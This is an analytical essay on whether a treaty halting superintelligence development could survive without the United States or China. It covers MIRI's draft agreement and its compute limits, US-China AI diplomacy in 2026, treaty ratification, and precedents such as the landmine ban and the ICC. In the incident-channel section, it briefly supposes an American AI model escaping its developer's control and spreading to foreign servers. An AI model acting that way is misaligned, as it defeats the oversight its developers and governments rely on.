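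Inequality can also make cooperation easier when a large state gains enough from its own restraint to act alone. According to Barrett, a ban on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer was worth so much to each industrial country that it would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The difficulty was bringing in the poorer countries and stopping production from moving to them.

Replacing the sum with the weakest-link rule changes the example more sharply. Suppose restraint is worth 10 to each of the ten equal states if all of them take part, and nothing otherwise. If all ten take part, each gains 6.5 after subtracting the 3.5 it spends, and a state that left would lose that whole gain. If one stays out, the other nine each spend 3.5 for no benefit. So no state has a reason to leave a complete agreement or to join one that is sure to stay incomplete.

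Game theorists call this an assurance problem, because each state will cooperate if it is confident that the others will. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by breaking the rules whatever the others do. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) distinguishes the two problems by the payoffs to two identical actors: T for breaking the rules while the other keeps them, R for both keeping them, P for both breaking them, and S for keeping them alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. If T is no greater than R, so that an actor gains nothing by breaking the rules alone, it is an assurance problem.

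The paper argues that AI development meets the conditions for the harder problem. MIRI treats superintelligence more like an assurance problem, arguing that nobody gains by building machines that then go rogue. Who is right depends less on the technology than on what leaders believe about it. A government that expected superintelligence to destroy its own country would have no reason to break away, but one that expected to control it might value that power more than anything a treaty could offer. A frontier power that refused to join would probably hold something like the second view, or doubt that superintelligence was close enough to matter.

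That power is also the main difference between an AI holdout and the outsiders in Barrett's model. The six outsiders in the ten-state example free-ride on the four members but leave them no worse off than they would be without a treaty. An AI power that carried on while the others paused could gain a military and economic advantage over them. If that advantage reduced each member's payoff by more than the 0.5 it nets from the agreement, all four would be better off with no treaty. The outsider would gain more than a free ride, so it would have even less reason to join.

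The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects that if one state rushed to build superintelligence and the others were unsure they could stop it, those with their own computing hardware might abandon the agreement and try to build it too.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 shows how much a halt would have to control. Its fifteen articles prohibit any party from developing superintelligence or allowing anyone in its territory to do so. Because nobody can tell in advance what a new model will be able to do, the draft limits the amount of computation used in training. It measures this in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform:

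- Parties prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek used about three times that for its V3 model.
- Parties must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and obtain approval for them.
- Developers may not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

To enforce these limits, the draft would give each party 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move them into monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so a small unregistered group would be of little use to a party trying to cheat. The draft also restricts research, because better methods have cut the computation needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year.

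The United States and China would run the system. They would be the first, and perhaps the only, members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus and can veto its technical body's decisions. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each medium-sized training run in person. Both countries would also have to agree before inspectors could visit a suspicious site at short notice. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and in that time hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

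Scher and colleagues say the treaty differs from the NPT because a single failure could be fatal. The NPT has been useful even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. The draft treats the creation of one superintelligence outside the treaty as comparable to a mass nuclear war. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) describes wartime alliances between rivals, such as Britain and the Soviet Union's against Germany, as a better comparison for a treaty that would also bind the superpowers. That comparison also assumes that the main rivals are on the same side. If one of them stayed out to pursue superintelligence, that rival's laboratories would be the source of the danger the alliance was meant to defeat.

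### How the MIRI team would contain holdouts

The MIRI Technical Governance Team does not think every country has to join at the start, but it lists several ways non-parties could weaken the agreement without building superintelligence themselves. Researchers could move to a non-party country and take their knowledge with them. A party could secretly carry out prohibited work in a country without inspectors. Companies in non-party countries could undercut competitors that had to pay for compliance, which would make businesses elsewhere lobby against joining. Members would also have to spend money monitoring even a harmless non-party.

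The team proposes a combination of rewards, pressure and the denial of chips. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. Non-parties could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and members could ban imports of their AI services. Members would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise assist prohibited research anywhere. If a non-party still moved towards superintelligence, members could restrict its trade, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the United Nations Security Council. As a last resort, the draft allows cyber or military action against the project, which would risk nuclear war if the target were the United States or China.

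The argument is strongest on chips. A country that cannot make chips has only those it has already bought, and these wear out and become obsolete. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The coalition could use those years to find that country's data centres and cut off its supplies.

Better algorithms could weaken this control. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a project could reach the same capability after two years with a ninth of the computation. A December 2025 post on the MIRI team's blog suggests that the rate for catching up with existing models might be as high as 60-fold a year. The team accepts that progress outside the agreement could eventually cancel the agreement's advantage in chips. It expects this to take many years for a state with little compute,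 though the 60-fold estimate makes that less certain.

### What changes when one of the two is outside

When the MIRI team writes that partial adoption need not ruin the agreement, it has in mind a coalition that already includes both frontier powers. Scher and colleagues state plainly that no agreement would be viable without the two of them. Most of the measures against holdouts depend on this:

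| Measure | With both powers inside | With one of them outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Council | The two powers govern by consensus | One power governs alone, or the parties need a new council |
| Approval of training runs | Inspectors from both countries approve them | The absent power's own runs escape inspection |
| Chip denial | Non-parties lose access to almost all advanced chips | The absent power designs leading chips (United States) or makes a growing share of its own (China) |
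| Trade rewards and penalties | Almost every country depends on one power or the other | The absent power can trade with other holdouts and retaliate against the parties |
| Appeal to the Security Council | Neither power has a reason to block action against a holdout | The absent power can veto action against itself |
| Intelligence | Two of the best-equipped services look for secret projects | One of those services works for the holdout |

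A party could still monitor its own data centres, share what it learned with other members, and forbid its own researchers to help the absent power. These measures would do less good against a frontier power than against a small holdout, because a frontier power already has its own researchers and data centres.

The draft's arrangement for Taiwan would also fail if the United States stayed out. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but accepts nuclear inspections through a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories. Without the United States, the parties would have to find another way to bring in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips.

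### Why pressure works differently on the two powers

The MIRI team's historical examples are North Korea, Iran and Iraq. All were much weaker than the countries that pressured them, yet the results were mixed. After North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions under Resolution 1718, but the country kept its programme. A cyberweapon, reportedly American and Israeli, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its programme in return for relief from most sanctions, but Israel and the United States still bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. If years of sanctions did not stop North Korea, similar pressure is unlikely to stop a frontier power that sees AI as vital to its security.

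The size of the American and Chinese economies is part of the reason. Most countries could stop trading with North Korea at little cost. Cutting trade with the United States or China would damage almost every economy that tried it, and the target could retaliate. Threats of sanctions are most effective when they come from a much larger economy. Just Security's *How International Law Could Help Preserve Nonproliferation in East Asia* notes that South Korea and Japan could face American sanctions if they sought nuclear weapons. No comparable power could threaten the United States in this way.

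The two countries' place in the chip supply chain also protects them, though not equally. An embargo against the United States would require Dutch, Korean and Taiwanese companies to cut off their most important partners. China is more exposed because it is short of advanced chips. If the United States and its allies joined the agreement, they could slow Chinese development but not stop it.

The Security Council could not make up for the absence of the United States or China, because both are permanent members and either can veto a binding resolution. The Council was able to impose sanctions on North Korea because neither country used its veto. Scher and colleagues accept that permanent members will join an agreement only if it serves their own security and economic interests, so the parties would have to persuade them.

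If the United States and China led a halt, they could therefore contain most countries that refused to join. Either of those two could probably defeat the halt by staying out, though this is less certain for China because it needs foreign chips. Much depends on how long the halt has to last. Scher and colleagues want one that could continue for decades. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Parties that could only delay an absent power would not achieve a halt lasting decades. A delay of about five years might still help if researchers used the time to make AI safer and the absent power adopted what they found.

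## Where Washington and Beijing stand

Neither the United States nor China is a party to any treaty on AI. President Trump's administration objects to global rules on AI in principle. The Chinese government calls for global rules but has accepted no international limit on what Chinese laboratories may build. No treaty that would halt or cap training is open for signature, so neither government has had to decide whether to join one. The best evidence of how they would respond is how they have treated weaker agreements.

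### What each has signed since 2023

Governments have met at a series of AI summits since 2023, and at a parallel series on military AI. The table lists the main texts from both series, two UN General Assembly resolutions, a European convention and a declaration from November 2026.

| Date | Text | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2023 | Call to Action on military AI, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
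| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, Britain | Signed | Signed |
| March 2024 | General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Proposed | Supported |
| May 2024 | Ministers' statement at the Seoul AI summit | Signed | Did not sign |
| July 2024 | General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity in poorer countries | Supported | Proposed |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | Signed, not ratified | Did not sign |
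| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action on military AI, Seoul | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| February 2025 | Statement of the Paris AI summit | Refused | Signed |
| February 2026 | Pathways to Action on military AI, A Coruña | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| February 2026 | Declaration of the New Delhi AI summit | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Did not sign | Did not sign |

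The United States has endorsed eight of these eleven texts and China six, even though China has called for global rules. The United States endorsed all seven texts that predate Trump's return to office in January 2025, but only one of the four since. China endorsed four of the earlier texts and two of the later ones.

Only the Council of Europe convention is legally binding. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, wrote it to keep uses of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not limit how capable models may become. It exempts national defence and leaves each party some choice over how to apply it to private companies. President Biden's administration signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, but the United States has not ratified it. China took no part in the negotiations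 and would need an invitation to join.

The United States openly changed its policy at the Paris summit in February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the closing statement, which about sixty countries supported. A year later the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against.

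The military summit in A Coruña, Spain, shows how other countries may react when both powers hold back. Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that only 35 countries endorsed its text, compared with about sixty at each of the two earlier summits. They think governments that are unsure of their standing with Washington find it hard to sign principles the great powers might oppose. The text was not enforceable and mostly contained common-sense steps, such as using AI in line with the laws of war, so signing would have committed the countries that stayed out to little. But relations between the United States and Europe had worsened at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to the two powers holding back.

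Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call with ten companies on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the US government, Google and Meta did not.

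Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Trump had publicly rejected that kind of regulation four days before the appeal.

### Opposite positions on global rules

Trump spoke against AI regulation on 19 November at the leaders' meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen, but news reports disagree about one word of the speech. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool notes, reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Kommersant's *Трамп пообещал заблокировать любое «глобалистское регулирование» ИИ* (2026), citing CBS News, has "globalist regulation" instead. "Robust"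 would also cover strict domestic laws, while "globalist" is aimed at international ones. Either version would exclude a global halt, and Trump added that the United States would not allow such controls.

Trump also called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. He used the administration's term "super intelligence", or SI, which since September 2026 has meant AI in general, not specifically the superintelligence that the MIRI draft would ban.

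On the same day, Xi Jinping asked for the two countries to work together against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi had called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Chinese officials said in July 2025 that it would help countries coordinate their rules, align technical standards and share the benefits of AI with poorer countries.

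Such a body could be useful, but it would not slow AI development. Xi does not appear to want a slowdown either. IANS reports that at APEC he called AI one of the "engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged governments to use it to upgrade their industries. China also has its own reasons to favour common standards and wider sharing of technology. It trails the United States in models and chips, and an organisation based in Shanghai would give it more influence over the rules. Its support for global governance is therefore weak evidence of whether it would accept a cap on its own training runs.

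### The limits China accepts on its own laboratories

China regulates AI services at home more closely than the US federal government does. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on training data and model outputs. If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content.

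These rules mainly govern what reaches the public. The 2023 measures do not apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public, so a company could train a very capable model and use it internally without passing the assessment. A government safety framework published in 2025 discusses people losing control of AI, but it is only guidance. Zhipu AI, one of China's main developers, joined the voluntary safety commitments that sixteen companies made around the Seoul summit in 2024.

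None of these measures caps computing power or capability, and Beijing could relax them without consulting another country. Neither China nor the United States has accepted a binding international limit on its laboratories, although American companies must obey foreign rules, chiefly the European Union's, when they sell abroad. The practical difference between the two countries is that China says it is willing to negotiate global rules, but nobody has tested that willingness with a draft that would restrict Chinese developers.

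### The September agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel

The two governments have been more willing to deal with each other than to join wider agreements. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months before Biden and Xi reached their agreement on AI and nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing on guardrails, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Before their second meeting, in Washington in September, Trump wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and said that China held the same position. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes the post. Xi still urged safeguards at the White House that day, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

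After the Washington meeting, the two governments made the same two commitments in separate statements. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the statements. Both announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session due by or in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, "Super Intelligence." The American statement uses it throughout, but the Chinese one refers to AI.

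Neither commitment restricts what a company may build. The incident channel is the more concrete of the two, and some commentators have compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. If an American model escaped its developer's control and spread to Chinese servers, a warning through the channel could save hours. But without an agreed threshold, officials would have to decide under pressure whether to admit an embarrassing failure to a rival.

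China's foreign ministry also announced that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Associated Press, carried by ABC News, 2026) describes the Chinese statement as light on detail and finds no major breakthrough in the summit overall. Some experts it cites still thought the steps were important because working groups can stop a problem from escalating.

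### Shenzhen, and promises without a text

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could help both countries, but each could still release a model that failed the tests.

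Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm encounter despite disputes over chips. Accounts of the meeting's two best-known AI results come from what American officials said afterwards.

The first is an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought guardrails would be good to have but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The guardrails could be anything from a shared list of forbidden uses to a duty to test new models.

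Bessent announced the second result on CNBC the following day, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him giving two versions of the promise. The broader version covers "any military decisions" that AI makes, which could include the choice of each target. The much narrower one says only that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. A commander could satisfy that version by approving an attack at the outset and leaving the rest to machines.

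The Chinese government's published account is much less detailed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wants to keep AI under human control and that Trump wants to cooperate on "super intelligence", but does not mention guardrails, military decisions or testing. EconoTimes likewise finds no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account. Official summaries are brief, so the leaders may well have agreed on more than Beijing published. But without a common text, neither government could easily show that the other had broken its commitments, and nobody has announced a way to check compliance.

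In the same week, on Monday 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. According to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), this limits several countries' freedom to offer Chinese companies such remote access. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, still the most advanced they can buy under licence.

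Bessent saw no conflict between competing with China and agreeing on military safeguards, and described America's lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A promise to keep humans in charge may fit that view, since it requires the leading country to give up little. A cap on training is harder to reconcile with it, because a cap would put America's lead at risk and Chinese officials might see it as a way to keep their country in second place.

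Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump announced on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). Trade may well take up much of their time, because the tariff cuts are unfinished and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Global Governance Media's preview, *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), lists support for "super intelligence" that benefits everyone among the themes.

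### Why an American signature would not settle the matter

If Trump or a successor signed an AI treaty, the signature alone would not bind the United States. Under the Constitution, the president can make a treaty only with the consent of two thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 67 must agree, so 34 can block it.

The president sends the signed treaty to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee can hold it indefinitely. If the committee approves it, the full Senate votes and may attach conditions. The president can complete ratification only after a successful vote, and may still decide not to. The United States signed the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1970 but has never ratified it.

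A clear majority in the Senate is often not enough to approve a treaty. In December 2012, senators voted 61 to 38 for a UN convention on the rights of disabled people, five votes short of the two-thirds needed. Weapons treaties can pass when both parties support them, as New START with Russia did in 2010 by 71 votes to 26. The Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections of November 2026, but neither party is near 67 seats, so an AI treaty would need substantial support from both.

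A president could avoid the two-thirds rule, since Congress can approve some international agreements by a simple majority in each chamber and presidents can make others on their own authority. Agreements a president makes alone are quick to conclude but easy for the next president to abandon. Even ratification offers limited protection, because presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Trump did with a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019.

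A halt would also need new American laws. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that many treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes legislation to carry them out. A treaty vote alone would be unlikely to allow inspectors to enter private data centres or officials to punish a company for an oversized training run. The need for legislation would give opponents a second chance to stop or weaken the agreement.

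In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties. The Communist Party controls the legislature, so a treaty that the leadership wanted would almost certainly pass. But China does not always ratify the treaties it signs. It signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 and has still not ratified it.

### Pressure for a change of course in the United States

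American policy may change. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not demand an immediate halt. Such tools matter for a treaty because governments can't commit to slowing down together without a way to do it and to check on each other.

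Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. In November, Amodei published a plan for American legislation. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to their own advantage.

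Some members of Congress want to go much further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, 2026). The bill has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress.

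These campaigns have not changed American law or produced a commitment to negotiate a treaty. Trump's language has shifted a little, from leaving AI "exactly where it is" in September to accepting undefined "minimum guardrails" in November. But he accepted the guardrails on the same day as the speech against regulation, three days after the new chip controls. His term runs until January 2029. That is more than two years away, several times the length of the American lead over China. Governments that want an AI treaty before then will have to persuade Trump or begin without the United States.

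## What treaties without the great powers have achieved

Governments that began an AI treaty without the United States or China would still want to change what those two countries do, even though a treaty binds only the states that join it. The United States has stayed outside several major treaties since the 1990s, and its responses have ranged from following most of the rules to punishing the people who apply them. Three of these treaties have a long enough record to study: the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, the Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 on climate change.

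### The theory of cooperation without a dominant state

Hegemonic stability theory, which dominated thinking about cooperation in the 1970s, holds that international rules need a hegemon, a state powerful enough to establish and maintain them. Such a state gains so much from open trade or stable currencies that it will bear most of the cost, and it can press others to contribute. The theory drew on the years after 1945, when the United States led the founding of the United Nations, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. If the theory is right, an agreement that the strongest state rejects should never form, or should soon decay.

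*Dispensing with the Indispensable Nation?* (Fehl and Thimm 2019) traces two rounds of replies. The first came when American economic power seemed to be declining but the postwar institutions survived. Robert Keohane argued in 1984 that states keep existing institutions even after the founder weakens, because the institutions give them information about one another and would be hard to rebuild. A year later, Duncan Snidal argued that a few middle-sized states can do the hegemon's job together if they gain enough from it as a group. The four-member agreement in Barrett's model works the same way.

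Keohane's argument does little to help supporters of an AI treaty, because they have no existing treaty to preserve. Snidal's is more relevant, provided the member states can produce enough of the benefit by themselves.

The second round began in the late 1990s, when the United States was at the height of its power and other governments concluded treaties over its objections. From both debates, Fehl and Thimm draw four questions for judging whether an agreement can work without the United States:

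- How much does the absent state matter to the problem and to the solution, and what could it do to obstruct the others?
- What would it cost to change the agreement so that the absent state would join, and would its government keep to the compromise? A later government might also join without one.
- Can other states lead, and can they form a coalition large and stable enough to fill the gap?
- Do private actors help or hinder? Campaigners pushed several treaties of the 1990s forward, while companies often opposed rules that their American competitors would escape.

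Fehl and Thimm examined these questions in nuclear arms control, climate policy and trade during Trump's first term. They concluded that the prospects for cooperating without the United States had improved, partly because China and other rising powers had gained influence, but that no single country or region could replace American leadership. An AI treaty might have to work without China as well.

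### How middle powers banned a weapon

Antipersonnel mines explode when a person steps on them or comes close, and they can kill civilians decades after a war ends. Governments first tried to restrict them in UN talks that required every state's agreement. The talks produced only modest limits because the states that used mines most would not accept more. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference of 50 states by inviting governments back to Ottawa fourteen months later to sign a complete ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada then worked with campaigners and a group of small and middle powers. The ban was signed by 122 countries in December 1997.

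At the final talks in Oslo, American negotiators presented five demands as a package. They wanted an exception for Korea, a later starting date, a different definition of a mine, stronger verification and a right to withdraw in a national emergency. The conference could decide by majority vote. It never voted, but Rutherford (1999), in *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions*, argues that the possibility of a vote deterred delegations from proposing changes they expected to be voted down. Supporters of the ban also feared that exceptions would weaken the stigma they hoped to attach to mines.

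American opposition may even have helped the ban. Petrova argues in *Status-Seeking and Non-Hegemonic Normative Development* that African and Latin American governments gained status by leading where a superpower held back, and that campaigners deliberately drew attention to the contrast.

The Mine Ban Treaty took effect on 1 March 1999, after 40 ratifications. It did not require any particular country to ratify, so no single government could block it. Parties may never use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land. The ban does not cover anti-vehicle mines.

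Most parties have kept these promises. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaigners' annual survey, counted 166 parties before the recent withdrawals. Ninety-four of them had finished destroying their stocks, which totaled more than 55 million mines. According to Global Rift, the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

Production and trade also shrank, even among countries that had not joined the treaty. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, and Amnesty International USA counted 41 that had stopped. Landmine Monitor still lists 12 non-parties that make or acquire the mines or have not ruled out doing so, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing them. In 2024, Goose said in *International Campaign to Ban Landmines Presentation for Mine Ban Treaty Panel* that nobody had confirmed any trade in these mines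 since the 1990s.

### American restraint and its causes

For more than two decades, the United States followed most of the treaty banning antipersonnel mines, though it had refused to join. Its forces last used the mines on any scale in 1991, and after that used a single munition, in Afghanistan in 2002. It stopped exporting them in 1992 and producing them in 1997. In 2014 President Obama's administration banned production and promised to look for a way to join the treaty, as Just Security's *U.S. Edges Landmine Treaty Path* reported. But the United States kept a stockpile of about three million mines, according to FCNL's *Understanding Landmines* (2020), a guide from a Quaker lobby group.

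The United States had stopped using and exporting landmines at least five years before the treaty was signed in Ottawa, and it stopped producing them in the year of the signing. The treaty therefore can't have started American restraint, though it may have prolonged it through the long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

In *Norms Without the Great Powers*, the political scientist Adam Bower argues that the treaty did influence the United States. He treats international law as part of a social system in which governments care what others consider acceptable. Once most countries had outlawed the weapon, a government that wanted to use it had to justify itself to allies, campaigners and its own public, even if it had not joined the treaty. Bower points to widespread changes in behaviour among countries that joined, with no great power enforcing the rules, and among countries that did not, including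 the United States.

Several non-parties accepted a complete ban on antipersonnel mines as an eventual goal, according to E-International Relations' *Review* of Bower's 2017 book on the subject. But Bower found that some of them promoted weaker rules elsewhere, which would restrict the mines without prohibiting them.

The treaty also put pressure on the United States through its allies' legal duties. It forbids parties to help anyone do what it prohibits, which raised the question of whether they could let the United States store mines on their territory. The United States removed its stocks from Italy, Norway and Spain. Germany and Japan held that mines on American bases were outside their jurisdiction, so the duty had less effect there.

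### What changed when mines seemed useful again

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have left the Mine Ban Treaty since December 2025. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five gave notice between June and August 2025 and cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again. DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (June 2026) listed 162 parties, which implies that one new state had joined.

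Ukraine is still a party but announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The other parties rejected this, because the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a state leave while it is at war. By then Russia, which is not a party, had used antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine for more than three years. Russia's conduct had persuaded some of the parties most exposed to it that the ban was too dangerous to keep.

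American policy had been unstable for longer. Trump's first administration let American forces lay self-destructing or self-deactivating mines anywhere in the world, and Biden's administration then limited American use to Korea (Stimson Center). In late 2024 Biden nevertheless announced two transfers of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. On 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Trump had cancelled the Biden policy. Hegseth's memorandum (Department of War, 2025) removes all geographic limits and lets regional commanders authorise the use of mines.

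In March 2026, American forces may have scattered mines in Iran. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asks about images of anti-vehicle mines near villages. The mines appear to come from the American Gator system, which can also deliver antipersonnel mines, but nobody has established that it did so in Iran. CBS News could not verify the images, and US Central Command declined to comment.

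The memorandum still limits American forces to mines that destroy themselves within 30 days and have a back-up mechanism that deactivates them. Commanders must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians and record where the mines are. Some of these rules come from a 1996 protocol that the United States has accepted. A government that opposes the ban has therefore kept part of the idea behind it, but only the part its armed forces can most easily accept.

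Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The Associated Press's *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Myanmar had the most, 1,891. Myanmar's government never joined the treaty, and the army and the militias fighting it use mines widely.

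### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression when national courts are unable or unwilling to do so. In July 1998, 120 states voted for its statute and seven, including the United States and China, voted against. The statute took effect in July 2002, after 60 states had ratified it, and 125 states were parties at the start of 2025. Russia signed the statute but never ratified it, and renounced its signature in 2016.

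Unlike the mine ban, the statute can apply directly to people from countries that never joined, because the court has jurisdiction over crimes committed on the territory of any state that has accepted its authority. Its judges issued warrants on this basis for President Putin in March 2023, over the deportation of Ukrainian children, and for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in November 2024.

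The International Criminal Court has no police and relies on its member states, which have a duty to arrest suspects. A warrant therefore restricts a leader's travel only as far as those states are willing to offend a powerful visitor. Putin stayed away from a summit in South Africa, a member, in August 2023. But Mongolia, also a member, received him in September 2024 without arresting him, and Hungary did the same for Netanyahu in April 2025.

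At the end of 2025, after the International Criminal Court had operated for 23 years, nine people stood convicted of the crimes it was set up to try. All nine had belonged to militias or other armed groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Uganda, Mali, the Central African Republic and Sudan. Only Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a Sudanese militia leader, came from a country that was not a party to the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty. The court could try him because the UN Security Council had referred the conflict in Darfur to it in 2005, when the United States and China abstained instead of using their vetoes. In 2014 Russia and China vetoed a similar referral of Syria.

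American governments have alternated between using the International Criminal Court and fighting it. In 2002 Congress authorised the president to use all necessary means to free any American the court detained. President George W. Bush's administration then persuaded about 100 governments to promise not to hand Americans over to it. In 2020 Trump imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor and a colleague over an investigation into American conduct in Afghanistan. Biden lifted the sanctions the following year.

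Trump restored the sanctions in February 2025, after the warrant for Netanyahu, and had extended them to eleven judges and prosecutors by the end of that year. The sanctions freeze their assets in the United States, bar them from entering the country and forbid Americans to provide them with services. One French judge described losing access to ordinary bank cards and online accounts. The court decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a European alternative. Inspectors for an AI treaty could face the same sanctions, and their work would probably depend even more on American software and cloud services.

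Bower finds that the court has influenced non-parties less than the mine ban has, though its rules have proved more resilient than many expected. The review in E-International Relations gives several possible reasons. The court demands larger changes from states and intrudes further on their sovereignty. It also needs more of their money and cooperation, so powerful states can obstruct it more easily. A halt to advanced AI would resemble the court in all these respects, since it would need inspections, intelligence and control over a major industry.

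### The Kyoto Protocol

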